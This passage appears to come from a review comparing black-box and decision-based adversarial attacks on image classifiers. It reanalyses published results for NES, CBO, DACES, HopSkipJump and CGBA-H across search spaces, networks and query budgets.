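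### Two optimizers in four search spaces

The nearest thing to a crossed table comes from a paper with a different aim. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, wanted to test consensus-based optimization, or CBO, as an attack. CBO keeps a population of candidates, here usually 50, and computes their weighted average

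c = Σ xᵢ exp(−αf(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(−αf(xᵢ)),

where f is the loss to be minimised and a larger α gives more weight to the best candidates. Every candidate then moves towards c and receives random noise. The noise in each coordinate is proportional to the candidate's distance from c in that coordinate, so the search narrows as the population agrees.

Roith and colleagues ran the same code for NES and CBO in several search spaces. The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the average number of queries over all images.

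| Search space | NES | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles, ε = 0.05 | 1.6%, 1,510 | 1.5%, 561 |
| 50 movable squares, ε = 0.05 | 29.6%, 5,256 | 20.9%, 2,388 |
| Low-frequency DCT, l2 limit of 3 | 31.3%, 5,443 | 80.4%, 8,243 |
| One pixel of any colour | 97.5%, 9,835 | 92.5%, 9,325 |

The first two rows share a norm and a limit, so they form a complete two-by-two comparison. Going from NES with squares to CBO with tiles cuts the query count by 4,695. The change of space accounts for 59% of that reduction, averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made. The square space is small but badly restricted, because the attacker adjusts only the side length and position of each square, 150 numbers in all, over a fixed pattern of stripes. The colours are random and never change.

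NES may also have had unsuitable settings there. Its default test step of 0.001 of the image width moves a square by less than a third of a pixel, which changes the image only if the square crosses a pixel boundary. CBO doesn't have this problem as long as its population is spread out.

The order of the optimizers reverses in the DCT row. The l2 norm alone does not explain this, because on CIFAR-10, with DCT patterns and the same l2 limit, CBO averaged 193 queries and NES 314. CBO does worse here because of something about the larger images or the harder task. Changing its noise so that each draw varies a single cosine pattern raised its success rate on Inception v3 from 19.6% to 59.1%. Roith and colleagues say that it still performs worse than NES, which succeeded on 68.7%. But over all images, the modified CBO averaged 4,757 queries, fewer than NES, and it also averaged fewer on ResNet-50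 and VGG-16. Its average perturbation on Inception v3 was 3.1, slightly above the stated limit, so this small advantage in queries is uncertain.

Drawing the noise as random squares made an even larger difference. When CBO did this while searching over pixels, its failure rate fell from 20.9% to 1.2% and its average from 2,388 queries to 344. The population also shrank from 50 to 10, which may have helped. Square Attack, which has a similar proposal and a much simpler rule for accepting changes, averages about 226 queries when each failure is counted as 10,000. CBO's more elaborate optimizer therefore gains nothing over random search when both use squares.

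Roith and colleagues tested consensus hopping, which samples around one point as NES does but weights the samples exponentially, as CBO does. With tiles on Inception v3, it averaged 1,517 queries and NES averaged 1,510, so the change in weighting made almost no difference. They also prove that, with many samples and small steps, both methods approximate ordinary gradient steps. CBO's advantage on tiles must therefore come from its spreading population, its step sizes or its initialization, but the experiments don't separate these.

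### An evolution strategy that sees only labels

In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos adapted diagonal CMA-ES to untargeted attacks that use only the predicted label. Their attack, DACES, minimises the l2 distance from the original image and adds a large penalty to any candidate that fails to fool the classifier.

Two changes make this workable. Labels give no guidance near the original image, where the search starts, so DACES widens its sampling distribution by a fixed factor each generation until a candidate crosses the boundary. It also varies how many of the 23 candidates it queries. At first it queries only the one closest to the original, then about 30% of them, and all 23 only near the boundary. This allows 80% more generations with the same query budget.

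DACES needs a small search space on ImageNet. Duwe and colleagues tried four reductions on ResNet-50, with 30,000 queries per image:

| Reduction | Numbers to search | Images fooled | Average l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, 16 by 16 grid | 768 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Bilinear, 14 by 14 grid | 588 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Middle pixel of each 3 by 3 cell | about 16,700 | 96% | 12.8 |
| One region of the image | about 81,000 on average | 87.5% | 28.8 |

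The gap between the upsampled grids and the other two is very large, even though the optimizer is the same in every row. Duwe and colleagues attribute the gap to the limit on which pixels the attack can change, but this explains only part of it. The region contains about 54% of all coordinates. If it also holds about half of the gradient's squared length, the flat approximation puts the boundary 1.4 times farther away, not 29 times. The same reasoning gives a factor of three for the middle pixels. The second column suggests that the number of step sizes also mattered, since diagonal CMA-ES had to adjust more than 20 times as many in the third row as in the first, and more than 100 times as many in the fourth. A matched test would give DACES 768 scattered pixels or 768 random groups.

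The comparison with an older attack, the (1+1)-CMA-ES of 2019, changes the optimizer instead, and both attacks use bilinear upsampling. Each figure below is the average of the median l2 distances for seven ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained.

| | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-CMA-ES, bilinear | 41.98 | 3.84 | 1.76 |
| DACES, bilinear | 21.19 | 2.94 | 1.76 |
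| DACES, nearest-neighbour | 20.08 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

The change of optimizer accounts for 95% of the improvement from the first row to the last at 1,000 queries, 62% at 10,000 and none at 30,000. The interpolation accounts for the rest. These shares don't generalize to other search spaces, because the two grids for DACES are so alike. In a comparison of DACES on tiles and on pixels, the search space would surely account for far more of the improvement.

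The optimizers were not compared on equal terms either. Duwe and colleagues ran the older attack with its original parameters, including its grid size, but used a program to tune 16 settings for DACES, including grid size, on 200 images and four networks. The older attack also starts with a large random perturbation that it has to shrink, which explains much of its poor results at 1,000 queries.

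In the ablations, DACES with default settings, or without the gradual widening at the start, did worse up to about 10,000 queries and about equally well afterwards. Querying the whole population every time hurt performance more, and at nearly all budgets. The early lead over the (1+1)-CMA-ES therefore comes partly from tuning and a better start, and partly from more efficient use of labels. By 30,000 queries the average lead is gone, but the two attacks rank in opposite order on different networks. On VGG-16, the older attack reached 1.07 and DACES with bilinear upsampling 1.92, while on an adversarially trained ResNet-101 they reached 2.13 and 1.74.

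### Where the ranking turns over

Duwe and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump, the Triangle Attack and CGBA-H on the same 200 images per network. The Triangle Attack looks for closer boundary points by adjusting the angles of a triangle that includes the original image. At 1,000 queries it was far ahead, with an average distance of 8.91 compared with 20.08 for DACES with nearest-neighbour upsampling. It then almost stopped improving and was last at 30,000 queries, with a distance of 5.46. On the two ordinary ResNets, DACES overtook it at about 3,000 queries, so the best attack at 1,000 queries was not the best at 10,000.

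The network matters as much. These are median distances after 30,000 queries:

| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | ResNet-101, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES, nearest-neighbour | 1.25 | 1.45 | 2.25 | 1.66 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES, bilinear | 1.36 | 1.07 | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.48 | 1.29 | 2.63 | 6.38 |
| CGBA-H | 4.36 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 11.15 |

CGBA-H produces by far the smallest perturbations on VGG-16 and the transformer, and by far the largest on the two ResNets. Duwe and colleagues suspect that the curvature of the decision boundary causes this difference. A problem with their setup could also explain it, since ordinary CGBA failed in most of their runs but did well in the CGBA paper's own untargeted tests. Those failures led them to use CGBA-H, the targeted version.

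Adversarial training raised HopSkipJump's median on ResNet-101 from 1.56 to 6.38, but DACES's only from 1.18 to 1.66. This fits Garcia and colleagues' finding that HopSkipJump gains most from a small grid on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. HopSkipJump searches pixels here, so its weaker result may come from the search space rather than from how it estimates gradients. The defended networks also take larger images, 299 pixels wide instead of 224, which makes a pixel search harder. But using coarse shapes doesn't always help an attack against adversarially trained networks. Square Attack uses them, and its performance collapsed in the targeted ImageNet test.

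Results for one defence may not carry over to another. In their first paper, Ughi and colleagues attacked a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.02. BOBYQA succeeded 1.15 times as often as Square Attack on the ordinary version and 1.59 times as often after defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. On the ResNet-50 of the later study, Square Attack beat BOBYQA at both of the limits in the table, with and without adversarial training. The two studies differ in network, defence and limit, and any of these differences could have reversed the order. In the first paper, Ughi and colleagues also warn that the attacks reduce the dimension in different ways on ImageNet, and suggest that this partly explains the parsimonious attack's lead there.

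Even with the search space fixed, which of two optimizers needs fewer queries can depend on the network. In targeted attacks on ImageNet tiles, Roith and colleagues found that CBO needed 55% more queries than NES on Inception v3, 6% more on ResNet-50 and 23% fewer on VGG-16, counting each failed attack as the full budget of 100,000 queries. They describe CBO as the worst of their methods for this task, which is true on Inception v3 but not on VGG-16.

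On small images, the attacks that depend on a reduced space lose their advantage. Duwe and colleagues used no reduction for DACES on CIFAR-100, which has 32-pixel images. HopSkipJump performed best on all three convolutional networks. On ResNet-34 it reached a median distance of 0.44 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.28 for DACES, but by 30,000 queries the distances were 0.11 and 0.13. According to the paper's abstract, DACES has the best average performance on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but in the paper's table of areas under the distance curve it comes third on CIFAR-100, behind CGBA-H and HopSkipJump. Duwe and colleagues kept the DACES settings they had tuned on ImageNet, apart from a smaller step size, so DACES may have had more to gain from retuning than its rivals.

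The CIFAR-100 transformer is a useful exception because it takes the same photographs enlarged to 224 pixels. On this model, CGBA-H, which normally searches low frequencies, was best at every budget, and HopSkipJump's median after 1,000 queries was three times CGBA-H's. The larger input size may be responsible, but the architecture is also different.

The choice of attack can make little difference when the query budget is very large and the images are very small. Roith and colleagues used CBO to search over pixels, with a million queries per image, against an adversarially trained MNIST network. The network still classified 88.53% of the images correctly, compared with 88.25% under Square Attack with the same total budget.

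Two attacks can also perform differently on the same image, which a ranking of averages doesn't show. Across the four ordinary ImageNet networks, the distances that DACES and CGBA-H found were within 10% of each other on only 14 of 800 images. Duwe and colleagues therefore calculated what an attacker would achieve by running all the attacks and keeping the best result for each image. Leaving out DACES raised the average distance from 1.44 to 2.26. About two thirds of that increase came from the adversarially trained ResNet-101 alone.
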